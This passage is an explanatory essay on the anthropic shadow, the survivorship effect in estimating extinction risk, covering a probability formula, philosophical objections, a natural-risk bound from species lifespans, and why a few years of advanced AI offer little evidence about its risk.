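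Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe has probability p of happening in some period, and humanity survives it with probability s. There are then two ways for people to be alive afterwards. Either the catastrophe did not happen, which has probability 1 − p, or it happened and they survived, which has probability ps. Among the histories that leave anyone alive, the share that contain a catastrophe is:

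ps / (1 − p + ps)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening (p) and people have a 10 percent chance of surviving it (s). Only about 9 percent of the possible histories with survivors then include the catastrophe, although it happens in half of all possible histories. If nobody can survive it, survivors never find one in their past, however large p is. The claim that every past prediction of human extinction was wrong would therefore be true in any world where someone could make it.

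Some philosophers think this reasoning proves less than it seems to. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the effect does not bias risk estimates in the way survivorship bias does. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, if the extinction risk had been 10 percent a year since 1949, humanity would have had only about 3 chances in 10,000 of surviving until now, so people can reasonably conclude from their survival that the risk was not that high.

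How much we can conclude from having survived so far depends on whether people should count their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled. The answer matters less for moderate risks. Counting survival in full multiplies the odds of a 1 percent annual risk since 1949, relative to no risk, by 0.46, while not counting it leaves the odds unchanged. So 77 years of survival are at most weak evidence that the danger was absent.

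The selection problem also does not apply to smaller disasters or near misses, so it does not affect the record of the shuttle or leaded petrol. Researchers can partly get around it even for extinction. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019 that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They based the estimate on the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed, then compared it with how long other mammals and early human species lasted. They used those species because their extinctions did not prevent people from being here to study them.

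Their estimate covers asteroids and volcanoes but not recent technologies. Advanced AI has hardly any historical record. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and even if survival counts fully as evidence, four safe years would only multiply the odds of a 1 percent annual risk, compared with no risk, by 0.96. Even this overstates the evidence, because the models of those years could not do most of what people fear from advanced AI.
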